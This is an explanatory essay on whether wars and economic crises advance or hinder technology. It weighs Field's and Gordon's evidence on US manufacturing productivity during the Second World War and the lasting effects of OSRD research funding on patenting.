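# Do wars and economic crises speed up or slow down technological progress? The evidence from economic history

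## How can we tell whether a shock sped up or slowed down technology?

Economic historians have disagreed for more than a century about whether wars and economic crises advance technology or set it back. Economists call such events shocks, meaning sudden disturbances that come at least partly from outside the ordinary working of an economy. Most of the modern evidence comes from the Second World War, the Cold War, the Great Depression of the 1930s and the financial crisis of 2008.

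### Sombart against Nef

In 1913 the German economist Werner Sombart published *Krieg und Kapitalismus* ("War and Capitalism"). *Werner Sombart and the Deep Origins of Creative Destruction* (Diebolt, Diebolt and Mishra, 2026) reconstructs the book's argument page by page. Sombart granted that war destroys, but argued that capitalism would not exist without it. In his most technological example, shipyards and metalworks that served the military used so much timber that they ruined Europe's forests. The scarcity drove people to find substitutes, first coal and then coke (coal baked until it is pure enough to smelt iron). Sombart thought this switch led to the industrial growth of the nineteenth century.

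The American economic historian John U. Nef argued the opposite case in *War and Human Progress* (1950). The Society for the History of Technology's biographical notice, *John U. Nef*, describes the book as a response to the Second World War and the atomic bomb, and as a challenge to Sombart among others. Much of the evidence was already in Nef's earlier essay, *Wars and the Rise of Industrial Civilization, 1640-1740* (1944), which traced the two inventions he thought most important for later industry, the steam engine and the smelting of iron with coke, to peaceful needs. Mine owners wanted an engine to drain coal pits, and people wanted the coal mainly for heating, cooking and civilian trades. Coke seems to have come from brewers' suppliers, who used it to dry malt. Ironmasters then made little use of coke smelting until 1775, some sixty-five years after its discovery. Nef asked why, if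 military needs had been guiding inventors, they took so long to relieve the armies' most urgent shortage, metal.

Nef accepted that military work can help technological progress. Furnaces, machines and harbours built for war may later serve trade, industry may adapt improvements first made for weapons, and urgency may draw more talent into technical problems. But he thought that military questions also pulled inventors away from the more numerous questions of peacetime industry, and that England would almost certainly have taken the lead in practical invention even without its wars.

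Joel Mokyr, a historian of technology, sided with Nef. A passage from Mokyr's *The Lever of Riches* (1990), reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), concludes that the most warlike states of the century before the Industrial Revolution gained little technology from their expensive wars. Still, Nef's 1944 essay is weak evidence about total war because it covers a period in which, by his own account, commanders avoided battle and weapons improved slowly. A 1965 review in The New York Review of Books criticized his later essays for repeatedly trying to show that what he believed to be good, including peace, had also been historically effective. The review added that it is very hard to prove that war never advanced economic progress. Nef himself conceded that the effects of war vary with time and place.

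They vary partly because a war or a crisis acts on technology through several channels at once:

- Demand: large orders give firms a reason to expand and experience in production, and a slump takes both away.
- Research money: governments at war often spend heavily on research, while firms in a recession may cut theirs.
- Redirection: officials and customers move scientists from one set of problems to another.
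- Destruction: bombing and bankruptcy wipe out factories, laboratories and half-finished projects.
- Loss of people: scientists and engineers die, flee or never finish their training.
- Shortage: a blockade or a scarce material gives inventors a reason to find a substitute.
- Credit: when banks stop lending, young firms cannot pay for projects that will earn nothing for years.

Theory alone cannot tell us the net effect of a shock. Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, builds a growth model in which military spending takes resources from civilian investment but also, up to a point, raises productivity through defence research. In the model's baseline, growth is 1 per cent a year without military spending, peaks near 1.4 per cent when the military takes about 3 per cent of output, and falls to about 0.6 per cent when it takes 8 per cent. But Chakraborty chose the numbers behind the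 two opposing effects to produce this rise and fall, rather than estimating them from data, and different numbers would give a different curve.

### Measuring technical progress

Technology here means the methods people use to turn labour, equipment and materials into goods and services. Nobody can observe the stock of methods directly, so economists usually start from productivity, which is output relative to the inputs used to produce it. As Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) points out, American manufacturing output rose substantially during the Second World War, but a country can produce more without becoming more productive if more people work longer hours with more machines.

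The standard correction is growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into a part due to labour, a part due to capital (machines and buildings) and a remainder. Economists call the remainder growth in total factor productivity, or TFP:

TFP growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

The weights are the shares of income that go to workers and to the owners of capital, roughly 70 and 30 per cent. If employers pay for each input about what it adds to production, a 1 per cent increase in labour should raise output by about 0.7 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in capital should raise it by about 0.3 per cent. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, labour by 1 per cent and capital by 4 per cent. Labour accounts for 0.7 percentage points and capital for 1.2, which leaves 3 − 0.7 − 1.2 = 1.1 points for TFP.

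Because TFP is a remainder, it contains every error in the other terms. In 1957 Robert Solow attributed seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to the remainder. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2017), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer made a fuller allowance for rising education and skill between 1899 and 1941, which raised their estimate of growth in the quality of labour from about 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent a year. Crediting more of the growth to better schooling lowered their estimate of TFP growth from 1.7 to 1.3 per cent a year, and its share of the growth in output per hour to 60 per cent. Errors in measuring capital also distort TFP. The economic historian Alexander Field first estimated that American manufacturing TFP fell by 0.55 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, but his estimate rose to 1.40 per cent once he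 had counted factories that the government owned.

Booms and slumps also distort measured TFP. When orders collapse, idle machines still count as capital, so measured TFP falls even if technology has not changed. Because TFP is procyclical (it rises in booms and falls in recessions), the choice of years can greatly change the measured growth rate. Economists usually address this by comparing two years in which the economy was in a similar state. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, measures from 1941, when less than 5 per cent of American military spending for 1940–45 had taken place, to 1948, when unemployment was 3.8 per cent and factories had returned to civilian work.

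### Unit costs and patents

Unit costs seem a more direct measure, but they are hard to compare when the product changes. In many wartime factories, the cost of each unit fell as the plant gained experience with a product, an effect called learning by doing. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers, first the B-24 and then the larger B-29. Costs fall throughout the first production run, rise sharply when the plant retools for the new bomber, and then fall again. Productivity rises in almost every month, yet it may be no higher at the end than at the beginning. That depends on how many B-24s a B-29 was worth. B-29s cost about three times as much on average. If one did the work of three B-24s, the cost of a given amount of bombing power had not changed; if it did the work of two, that cost had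 risen by half. The government was the only buyer, so there was no market price to show what a B-29 was worth relative to a B-24.

Patents are useful because they record each invention with its date and technical field. But a simple count weights a new kind of bottle cap the same as the transistor. It also leaves out inventions that firms keep secret, and wars make this worse because governments order patent offices to withhold sensitive applications. A fall in wartime patents may therefore mean that people were inventing less, or that they were working on inventions they couldn't publish.

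Researchers try to account for differences in importance by weighting each patent by the number of later patents that cite it. Citation habits differ between fields and have changed over time, and American patents only began to print citations routinely in 1947, so the measure is weaker for earlier inventions. A newer method uses computers to compare the wording of patents, and labels as "breakthroughs" those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. This method doesn't need citations, but war can distort both measures. If a government sends thousands of engineers into radar, many later patents will involve radar, and the early radar patents will score highly partly because of that decision.

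### Level, direction and frontier

Even a perfect measure would leave room for confusion, because people who say that a war "advanced technology" mean several different things.

A shock can raise the level of productivity once or make it grow faster for a long time. Suppose productivity grows by 2 per cent a year. If a shock lifts it by 5 per cent once and growth then returns to 2 per cent, productivity stays 5 per cent higher than it would have been. If a shock instead raises growth to 2.25 per cent, the effect is barely visible at first, but it matches the one-time gain after about twenty years and reaches some 16 per cent after sixty. The economist Robert Gordon claims that the Second World War moved American productivity to a permanently higher level, and evidence about growth rates decades later does not directly test that claim. The choice of model can also determine which effect a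 study finds. Chakraborty notes that military spending changes the long-run growth rate in the paper's own model, whereas it would mainly change the level of income in the older kind of model that Solow developed. A war may also merely bring an invention forward. If penicillin in quantity would have come ten years later anyway, the gain lasts ten years.

How much people invent is a separate question from which fields they work in. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in a 2015 post on the blog Crooked Timber that war favours development at the expense of research. He said that penicillin, nuclear energy and computers all rested on work from the 1920s and 1930s, which wartime governments then pushed into use. The economist Lionel Edie had claimed that America was getting forty or fifty years of scientific progress in two or three. Nef replied in 1944 that Edie was thinking of machines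 and devices, whose inventors draw on a stock of theory that they do not fully replace. Counting only devices will therefore overstate how much a shock helped technology if it moved people out of basic science.

Productivity can also rise when a country catches up with the technological frontier, the best methods known anywhere, even if the frontier itself does not move. In the early eighteenth century, French manufacturers adopted English ways of mining and of making glass with coal, so French productivity could rise without anyone inventing anything new. Similarly, a bombed country that rebuilds with the best foreign machinery may have very fast TFP growth for twenty years, which is good evidence about recovery but not about whether war creates technology.

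### What would have happened otherwise

Most of the disputes are about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the war or crisis. A war in which TFP grew by 1 per cent a year slowed progress if TFP would have grown by 2 per cent in peacetime, and sped it up if TFP would not have grown at all. Nobody can observe that peacetime growth, so people who agree on every statistic from 1929 to 1948 can still disagree about the effect of the Second World War. Field assumes that, without the war, American manufacturing would have kept up its strong progress of the 1930s. A defender of the war's benefits has to argue that this progress was already running out and would have slowed even more in peacetime.

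Some readers of Quiggin's post disagreed with him on the same point. Quiggin argued that wartime development mainly displaced basic research, which the same people and money would otherwise have supported. One commenter objected that wartime projects used far more resources than basic research had ever received, and that most of these came from reduced household consumption and postponed investment. Another distinguished what a society could have done with the resources from what it would have done. The relevant counterfactual is what it would have done, and this makes war look better than Quiggin's comparison does, at least where peacetime governments would have spent little on science.

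Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places or fields that a shock hit with the change in similar ones that it did not. If the government gives war research contracts in one field and patents there rise from 100 to 160 a year, while patents in a similar field without contracts rise from 100 to 120, the estimated effect of the contracts is 60 minus 20, or 40 patents a year. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that would have raised both fields equally. It assumes that patents in the two fields would have risen by the same amount without the contracts, which is wrong if officials picked a field that was about to grow faster anyway. Economists use this kind of comparison to study American wartime research contracts.

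Even when the assumption holds, the method measures the contracted field's gain relative to the other field, not the change in the national total. Suppose instead that engineers move from the other field to the contracted one, so that patents rise from 100 to 120 in the contracted field and fall from 100 to 80 in the other. The estimate is again 40, but the country has 200 patents a year before and after. The method cannot distinguish this shift, called crowding out, from real growth. Spillovers, which are benefits that reach people other than those who paid for the research, cause the opposite error. If discoveries in the contracted field help inventors in the other one, patents in the comparison group rise too and the estimate is too small. The method also misses a burden that falls equally on every field, such as a military draft that takes young scientists from all of them, because the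 subtraction cancels it out.

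## Did the Second World War make American industry more productive?

American factories built more than 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and 1945, and American shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, which were plain cargo vessels based on a British design of 1879. The labour needed to build each plane or ship fell steeply as production continued. Robert Gordon and Alexander Field agree on this, but disagree about whether wartime production left American manufacturing more productive after the war.

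### Gordon's argument

Gordon argues in chapter 16 of *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the war made American industry more productive. Economists broadly agree that American TFP grew unusually fast in the middle of the twentieth century. Gordon places the fastest growth in the 1940s and calls the war "perhaps the most important contributor" to it. In the passages that Field quotes from the chapter, Gordon argues that factories learned to produce more efficiently under wartime pressure, then used the same methods to fill a flood of civilian orders when peace came. He says the gain was permanent because "people do not forget". He treats the shipyards as representative of all manufacturing, since every part of it had made military equipment or components.

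This argument holds only if firms gained more from what they learned in wartime production than they lost to the disruption, and if those lessons were useful for the cars and refrigerators they went back to making. Field denies both claims but thinks that refuting the second is enough. He argues that even if wartime factories became more efficient, most of what firms learned concerned products they soon stopped making.

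### Field's calculation

Field looks at manufacturing because the benefits of war production should be easiest to see there. Field estimates that between 1941 and 1948 manufacturing output grew by 1.98 per cent a year and hours of labour by 1.94 per cent, so output per hour hardly changed. Capital grew by 6.75 per cent a year. In the growth-accounting formula this gives:

TFP growth = 1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 6.75) = −1.40 per cent a year

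Workers in 1948 had much more plant and equipment than workers in 1941 but produced about the same amount per hour. Field estimates that TFP in manufacturing grew by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941. Seven more years at that rate would have raised it by about 24 per cent, but on his estimate it fell by about 9 per cent between 1941 and 1948.

The capital figure matters most here. Counting the government's factories makes the manufacturing capital stock 8 per cent larger in 1941 and 32 per cent larger in 1948. Field points out that much of the wartime equipment was suited only to products that were discontinued after the war. These machines still count as capital, so part of the measured fall in TFP may reflect equipment that was no longer useful rather than worse production methods. But his first estimate showed a fall even without the government's factories. For TFP to come out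 flat, capital would have to have grown by only about 2 per cent a year, roughly half as fast as private capital alone. The evidence that productivity did not rise is therefore stronger than the evidence on how far it fell.

Field treats 1941 as a peacetime year, although the United States entered the war that December, because factories had by then completed only one in twelve of the war's aircraft and the government had rationed little apart from machine tools. By 1948 the mix of products was again close to that of 1941. Ships, aircraft and other transport equipment apart from cars made up 2.2 per cent of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7 per cent in 1944 and 2.7 per cent in 1948. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, also estimated that TFP fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944 and by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945.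 He has less confidence in his figures for the war years, when the government controlled many prices and quantities.

The decline was confined to a few sectors, of which manufacturing was the most important. Field estimates that TFP in the private economy outside farming still grew by about 1.3 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. Most of the gain came from shops and wholesalers, railways, and electricity and gas companies, which had gone short of equipment while the government paid for new factories. Gordon could therefore be right that the American economy was more productive after the war than before it, but he based his argument on factories, which were not the main source of the gain.

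### Why productivity can fall while every product gets cheaper

An example with invented numbers, based on the switch from the B-24 bomber to the B-29, shows how this can happen. Suppose the first B-24 takes 100 hours of work and the last takes 60, while the first B-29 takes 240 hours and the last takes 144. The hours have fallen by 40 per cent for both planes. If a B-29 does the work of two B-24s, the factory ends up spending 72 hours on the equivalent of one B-24, compared with 60 just before the switch, so productivity has fallen. If a B-29 does the work of three, the figure is 48 hours and productivity has risen.

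Most of American heavy industry went through a switch like this in 1942. Car production stopped on 22 February, and firms melted down half-finished assemblies and many of their specialised tools. Companies with decades of experience making cars then began making products new to them. Rockoff (2025) writes in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* that Field compares this to Ford's change from the Model T to the Model A, when the company's output fell from about 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927. American manufacturers had to switch twice, into war production and back out of it. Shortages of rubber and other materials, and hoarding by firms, also often interrupted production.

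Unit costs also left out some of the work. Car companies that mass-produced aircraft could not keep up with the military's constant requests for design changes, and Ford eventually refused to accept more of them at its huge Willow Run plant. Pilots therefore flew thousands of new planes straight from the factory to one of 19 modification centres, where mechanics replaced newly installed equipment. The plants' monthly reports of hours worked covered the standard aircraft before these modifications.

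The dispute over munitions prices is about how to add all these products together. Statisticians estimate how much the factories produced by dividing the money spent by a price index. If the index rises too slowly, output and productivity look too high. In 1944 munitions made up about 40 per cent of manufacturing and, like the bombers, they had no market price. According to Field, two economists at the Commerce Department had such poor data in 1943 that they assumed munitions prices were flat. In the late 1970s the government began constructing a price index for defence. It later extended the index back to the war, for which it shows prices falling.

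That index fits the records of falling unit costs, but as the bombers show, those records do not settle what happened to prices when models changed. Field sides with three wartime researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research, Simon Kuznets, Solomon Fabricant and Geoffrey Moore, who disagreed with the optimists. He uses the prices of consumer goods instead, accepting that this is open to question for weapons but arguing that the alternatives may be worse. The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production does not solve the problem either, because by 1944 more than half of it consisted of hours worked, marked up by an assumed growth in productivity. Productivity estimates based on it therefore partly reproduce that assumption.

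Nobody has resolved this dispute for 1944, but it matters much less for 1948, when factories had returned to making consumer goods. This is a good reason to give more weight to Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 than to any estimate for the war years.

### What happened inside the aircraft plants

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), published in the American Economic Review in 2024, avoided the problem of prices by counting aircraft instead of dollars. Ilzetzki used the monthly reports that aircraft makers had to send to the Army Air Forces. They cover 61 plants and 83 models, in 204 combinations of plant and model that he calls production lines. Each report gave the hours of direct labour that went into the last plane delivered that month. Plants also reported the floor space they were using, which he took as his measure of capital.

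Comparing busy plants with quieter ones would have been misleading, because the military sent orders to the plants it expected to deliver quickly. Ilzetzki therefore needed changes in demand that were unrelated to a plant's own efficiency. He divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports, and predicted demand for each production line from that month's output of the same type at all other plants. If events at the front called for more bombers and fewer trainers, most bomber lines would get more work whether or not they were efficient. Economists call this kind of predictor an instrument. The method would fail if the military had chosen between bombers and fighters according to which it expected to become cheaper to build, but according to the wartime documents Ilzetzki quotes, battlefield needs came first.

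Ilzetzki found that a 1 per cent increase in demand raised a line's total factor productivity (TFP) by about a third of 1 per cent within a year. The increase was larger in plants that ran their machines for more hours than most at the start of the war. Their output per hour rose about 60 per cent more than in other plants, and their TFP rose about twice as much. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity. A plant with idle shifts can meet a big order by filling them, but a plant close to its limit would find adding hours very expensive, so it has more to gain from reorganising its work.

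Before the war, workers built aircraft almost by hand to each customer's specification. Under pressure of orders, firms switched to standard parts and a fixed sequence of operations, often with advice and managers from the car industry, which had worked this way for decades. Plants short of capacity also passed about 10 per cent of their production hours to subcontractors in the six months after a rise in demand, and they limited absenteeism better than other plants. Working the machines harder does not explain the results, because the typical plant's use of its capital peaked at the end of 1942 and then fell while output surged.

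Ilzetzki's findings support the first half of Gordon's argument better than any other evidence in this debate, and they may help explain why railways and shops did well when they were short of equipment. But they can't show that manufacturing as a whole became more productive. His method compares production lines in the same month, so it cancels out anything that affected every plant at once, such as a national shortage. It also treats each redesigned aircraft as a new model and measures productivity growth within each model, so the estimates leave out the productivity lost in changing from one model to the next, which is central to Field's argument. His data also become too sparse to show how long the gains lasted.

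### Doubts about learning curves

Gordon's other evidence, the fall in labour per ship and per plane, comes from an older body of work on learning by doing. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making a given aircraft falls in a regular pattern as the total number built rises. Economists later found the same pattern in the records of wartime plants, and it helped motivate theories in which growth comes from experience.

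Productivity did rise with experience, but it's harder to say why. If efficient plants win more orders, they will also gain more experience, and it will look as if the experience made them efficient. This seems to have happened in the aircraft industry. Ilzetzki found that production lines with more accumulated output had already been more productive during the previous twelve months.

Evidence from the Liberty ships also seriously weakens Gordon's argument, since he took the shipyards as his model for the rest of manufacturing. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used National Archives records on investment in the yards and the quality of the ships. He found that some of the apparent learning was the effect of more equipment, and that the yards had achieved part of the increase in productivity at the expense of quality. More than 100 Liberty ships sank within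 ten years of their launch because poor welds let the hull or deck fracture.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) find more support for learning from experience. They wanted to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, since costs may fall each year regardless of how much a plant has made. This is very difficult in peacetime because output usually grows steadily, so experience and time rise together. During the war, output rose sharply and then fell. Ford began making one model of armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production drastically by the following spring. The hours needed for each car still kept falling, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered and not just the current rate of production.

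Lafond and colleagues studied 152 monthly series on labour productivity, unit costs for more than 500 military products, and indices of contract prices. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time. This split does not show how much of the fall the war caused, because the time trend includes anything that improved all products together, and ideas that spread between war plants would be part of it. The effect of experience also varied greatly between products. Ilzetzki found that experience had only a brief effect on aircraft production lines once he took current production into account, though he warns that the two are hard to separate in his data. I would not treat either result as final, but both leave a substantial role for wartime demand.

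### Did the lessons last?

Field accepts that plants learned a great deal about making particular aircraft, but argues that almost all of this knowledge was useless by 1946. The United States built 18,482 B-24s and 12,731 B-17s, and production of both ended in 1945. It built only 742 B-52s, the main bomber of the next generation. He thinks firms learned a moderate amount about how to build aircraft quickly in general, and almost nothing that applied to manufacturing at large. A post-war study of the aircraft industry that Ilzetzki cites supports this. It found that aircraft firms had not used line methods before the war because they cost too much at peacetime volumes. A firm making a few hundred planes after the war would have faced the same problem.

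Field also counts the learning that the war prevented. Car makers stopped designing new models for thirty months. Broadcasters had introduced commercial television at the New York World's Fair in 1939, but the government banned the production of television sets from April 1942 to August 1945, and large-scale production began at least six years late. These losses were smaller than if the inventions had been cancelled, and some products made up the lost time.

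I think the best evidence against Field comes from a programme that taught methods rather than products. Between 1940 and 1945, the US government's Training Within Industry programme gave management training to firms in war production. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, collected data on all 11,575 firms that applied. Applicants may have been better run than other firms, so comparing them with firms that never applied would not be enough. In an earlier draft, *Not All Management Training Is Created Equal* (2019), they explain that they relied on close to random differences in which applicants got instructors.

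Trained firms' sales were 5.3 per cent higher in the first year, 21.7 per cent higher after eight years and 16 per cent higher after ten. *A Comment on Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022)* later reproduced these main results. Trained firms also adopted better management practices, and their gains spread to other firms in their supply chains. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the war taught manufacturers almost nothing of general use. But sales don't measure TFP, and a firm can increase its sales by taking them from a competitor, which doesn't raise national productivity. It's also unclear how much credit the war should get, since it gave the government a reason to offer the training, but the same training could have been offered in peacetime.

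Studies of the places that received war plants give mixed results. For security reasons, the government built some of its new plants at scattered sites away from big cities. Garin and Rothbaum (2025), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*, found that these plants had large and lasting effects on the surrounding areas, mainly by adding manufacturing jobs at relatively high wages. Men born there before the war earned about $1,200 (2.5 per cent) more a year as adults than men born in similar places without a plant, and the gains were larger for the children of poorer parents. Garin and Rothbaum think the men earned more mostly because better jobs were available when they grew up.

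Taylor Jaworski's *World War II and the Industrialization of the American South* (2017) is less favourable. Manufacturing boomed in the South during the war, but he did not find that counties with more wartime investment grew faster afterwards. The two studies cover different places and ask somewhat different questions, so both could be right. Neither directly tests whether American industry became more efficient, because a plant that brings good jobs to one county may have drawn workers and orders from another. But they show that the government's wartime factories were not all wasted, which matters because Field's estimate counts those factories as a large addition to capital that had brought little benefit by 1948.

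Rockoff accepts Field's finding that productivity fell, but suggests a benefit that would be harder to measure. He thinks success in the war may have made American engineers more confident and managers more willing to pay for their work. His father, a chemist at a small rubber company, filed an average of 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff found nothing in the later patents that came specifically from the war, and he thinks the company's growth probably explains most of the increase. Field replied that the claim about confidence is hard to evaluate, and that the same confidence may have helped lead the country into the Vietnam War.

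### Putting the two kinds of evidence together

The plant studies and the national figures are compatible because they measure different things. Ilzetzki estimates how much faster productivity grew on production lines that received more orders than others. Field estimates what happened to all of manufacturing after two changes of product, several years of shortages and heavy investment in specialised equipment. Even if workers on every line learn quickly, the losses from such upheaval can outweigh the gains. Other American military build-ups seem to have had a similar effect. Field cites work by Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro, who combined data on the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era expansions and found that manufacturing productivity fell in the first years after each jump in defence spending.

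Gordon's defenders could still argue that manufacturing TFP would have fallen even faster without the war, but that is hard to believe after the strong growth of the 1930s. They could also argue that the war's benefits came after 1948. This is possible, but manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.49 per cent a year between 1949 and 1973, less than half the rate of 1929–41. Slower growth doesn't prove that the war did harm, because progress might have slowed anyway, but it does mean there was no acceleration in manufacturing to credit to the war.

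I think Field is right about manufacturing as a whole, at least up to 1948, though his figure of −1.40 per cent probably overstates how much know-how was lost. Gordon's claim holds only in a much narrower form, which is that heavy demand made plants more efficient when they were short of capacity, and that firms kept some skills, such as better management, that they could use on any product.

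## What did wartime research programmes achieve, and did it last?

Field argued that most of what American factories learned during the war lost its value when they stopped making bombers. Knowledge from research could last longer, because how radio waves behave or how a mould kills bacteria does not change when a factory switches products. The best evidence comes from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which paid universities and firms for war research to supplement the army's and navy's own work.

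### How OSRD worked

Before 1940 the US federal government paid for very little research outside farming. Foundations and companies funded most university science, and many academics feared that public money would limit their freedom. In June 1940, eighteen months before the United States entered the war, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of civilian scientists to pay for weapons research. In 1941 Roosevelt turned it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge, and gave it money for weapons development and medical research as well.

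In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat draw on the agency's archives and count 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share and nearly twice the share at the peak of the Cold War.

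The armed forces told OSRD what they needed, and together they decided which of those needs new technology might meet. Projects had to help win the current war, so OSRD put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which it saw as weapons for a later war. It signed contracts with universities and firms, which kept their own staff and often the patents. In the First World War, the government had instead pulled scientists out of their laboratories. OSRD's Engineering and Transition Office advised on manufacturing the new devices, and its Office of Field Service helped get them into use at the front.

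OSRD chose contractors for quality and speed, so most of its money went to a few institutions. According to Gross and Sampat's working paper, *America, Jump-started* (2020), ten institutions received 60 per cent of it, and MIT, Harvard and Caltech alone received nearly half. Leaders of all three universities sat on OSRD's governing bodies.

### Radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb

By the late 1930s, before the war began, engineers in Britain, Germany and the United States already had radar that could detect aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. Their sets mostly used long waves, which needed large aerials and gave a coarse picture. Microwaves, which are much shorter, would allow sets small enough for a night fighter, but nobody could generate them with enough power. In early 1940 two physicists at the University of Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, solved this problem with the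 cavity magnetron. A British mission took one to the United States that September.

The Americans added people and organisation. Bush's committee set up the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, although Boston was not a centre of electronics. MIT had a few scientists who knew about microwaves, could attract more, and was close to an airport and the sea for testing. Its president, Karl Compton, also served on the committee. Radar was hard to divide into separate projects, so the laboratory brought together physicists from around the country, manufacturers and military users. The patent class that covers radar accounted for 0.2 per cent of American patents between 1933 and 1940, but 6.6 per cent of OSRD's patents.

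In its 1946 history of the laboratory, quoted by Gross and Sampat, MIT claimed that the project had in five years "advanced knowledge in its field by 25 years". MIT had an obvious interest in saying so, and the key component came from Birmingham. Still, the main early customers for radar were armed forces preparing for war, so peacetime engineers would have had much less reason to hurry.

Penicillin was further from use. Alexander Fleming noticed its effect on bacteria in 1928, but according to Invention & Technology's *From Death Comes Life*, the discovery impressed nobody at first, including Fleming. A group at Oxford purified penicillin and showed in 1940 that it could save infected mice, but nobody yet knew how to make enough to treat a single patient.

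OSRD's Committee on Medical Research helped to develop penicillin mainly by coordinating other people's work. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) describes how it persuaded drug companies to take part, passed information between them and a Department of Agriculture laboratory, and settled their disputes. Once the firms could make enough for testing, the committee paid for and organised the clinical trials. The War Production Board then contacted 175 possible producers, worked with about 20, and gave them equipment, materials and technical advice. By 1944 American firms made enough penicillin for the armed forces, and by 1945 enough for civilians.

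The committee also spent considerable sums on a different route, chemical synthesis, which it had thought more likely to succeed, but the effort failed. If it had funded only synthesis, there might have been no mass-produced penicillin during the war. The case is therefore good evidence for funding several approaches at once, but weaker evidence that a lack of research money had been the obstacle.

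The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, used the same principle on a much larger scale. Chemists in Germany had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. An OSRD section organised the early American work on controlled nuclear reactions at Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia, before the army took over. Nobody knew which method of making the explosive material would work, so the project tried several ways of enriching uranium while also making plutonium in reactors. Wartime research contracts produced about two-thirds of the patents in nuclear technology and X-rays that came from Berkeley's county between 1941 and 1948.

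These cases fit Quiggin's argument that war pushes earlier science into use. They don't tell us whether the United States was more inventive afterwards.

### Did the funded places keep inventing?

Gross and Sampat divided the country into what they call clusters, each of which is one field of technology in one county. An example is communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of MIT and Harvard. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research. In Middlesex communications it was 45.5 per cent. They then related this share to patenting from 1930 to 1970:

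log(patents) = β × log(OSRD share) + a constant for the cluster + a constant for the year

The cluster constant removes lasting differences between clusters, such as Middlesex always having had more inventors than a rural county. The year constant removes changes common to all clusters. β varies by year, so it measures how far clusters with more OSRD research pulled ahead of those with less over time.

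Until 1940, there was almost no relationship between a cluster's later share of OSRD research and its patenting, so the clusters that were about to receive the most research were not already growing faster than the others. The relationship strengthened sharply during the war, weakened when the contracts ended, and then strengthened for two decades. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters produced 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters without OSRD patents. In Middlesex, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and then dropped back to their pre-war level, but by 1965 they were more than ten times that level.

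The comparison would mislead if OSRD had picked fields and places that were about to grow quickly anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that officials chose projects for immediate military use and gave little thought to post-war markets. This is persuasive for places, where growth had been similar before the war, but less so for fields. The year constant removes growth common to all technologies, but not growth specific to electronics, which would probably have been fast after 1945 anyway. Because OSRD funded so much electronics, β could include some of that growth. However, when Gross and Sampat looked only at electrical and electronic clusters, they still found an increase of about 40 per cent by 1970.

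The whole effect came from the 5 per cent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. Boston gained a new speciality, but it already had plenty of inventors. These results show no sign that a research contract could turn a county with little patenting into a technology hub.

### Why the effect lasted

OSRD closed soon after the war, so its contracts cannot directly explain why the gap was still growing in the 1960s. Later patents that cite OSRD patents explain none of the growth, which is evidence against the idea that it came from people improving OSRD's inventions. Most of the growth came from organisations that had never held an OSRD contract. Citations are an imperfect record of influence, though, since an engineer who learned microwave techniques at MIT could use them for years without citing anything.

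Continued government funding, the more obvious explanation, does not seem to account for OSRD's lasting effect. Military research money did flow to many of the same places during the Cold War, and government-funded patents there grew about as fast as private ones. But Gross and Sampat found that OSRD's effect was similar in clusters with many government-funded patents after the war and in clusters with few. It also stayed the same when they adjusted for the government-funded share of each cluster's patents.

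They conclude that the war set off agglomeration, in which firms and people in the same field gain from being near one another. A town with several radar firms attracts radar engineers, who make it attractive to the next firm. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and firms can draw on the same university. The funded clusters developed in this way. Firms already there patented more, firms from other fields and counties moved their research in, and new firms started. Inventors increasingly cited patents from their own cluster. The largest patent holder's share of each cluster's patents fell, so the growth was not just the expansion of one dominant firm. The effect was about twice as large in places with a leading university.

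Agglomeration was probably a major cause, but Gross and Sampat's test does not fully rule out a role for the government. They measured that role by the patents from government-funded research. If a firm paid for its own research because it expected the Pentagon to buy the result, its patents would count as private. Military customers may therefore have helped agglomeration more than the test suggests.

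### More invention, or different invention?

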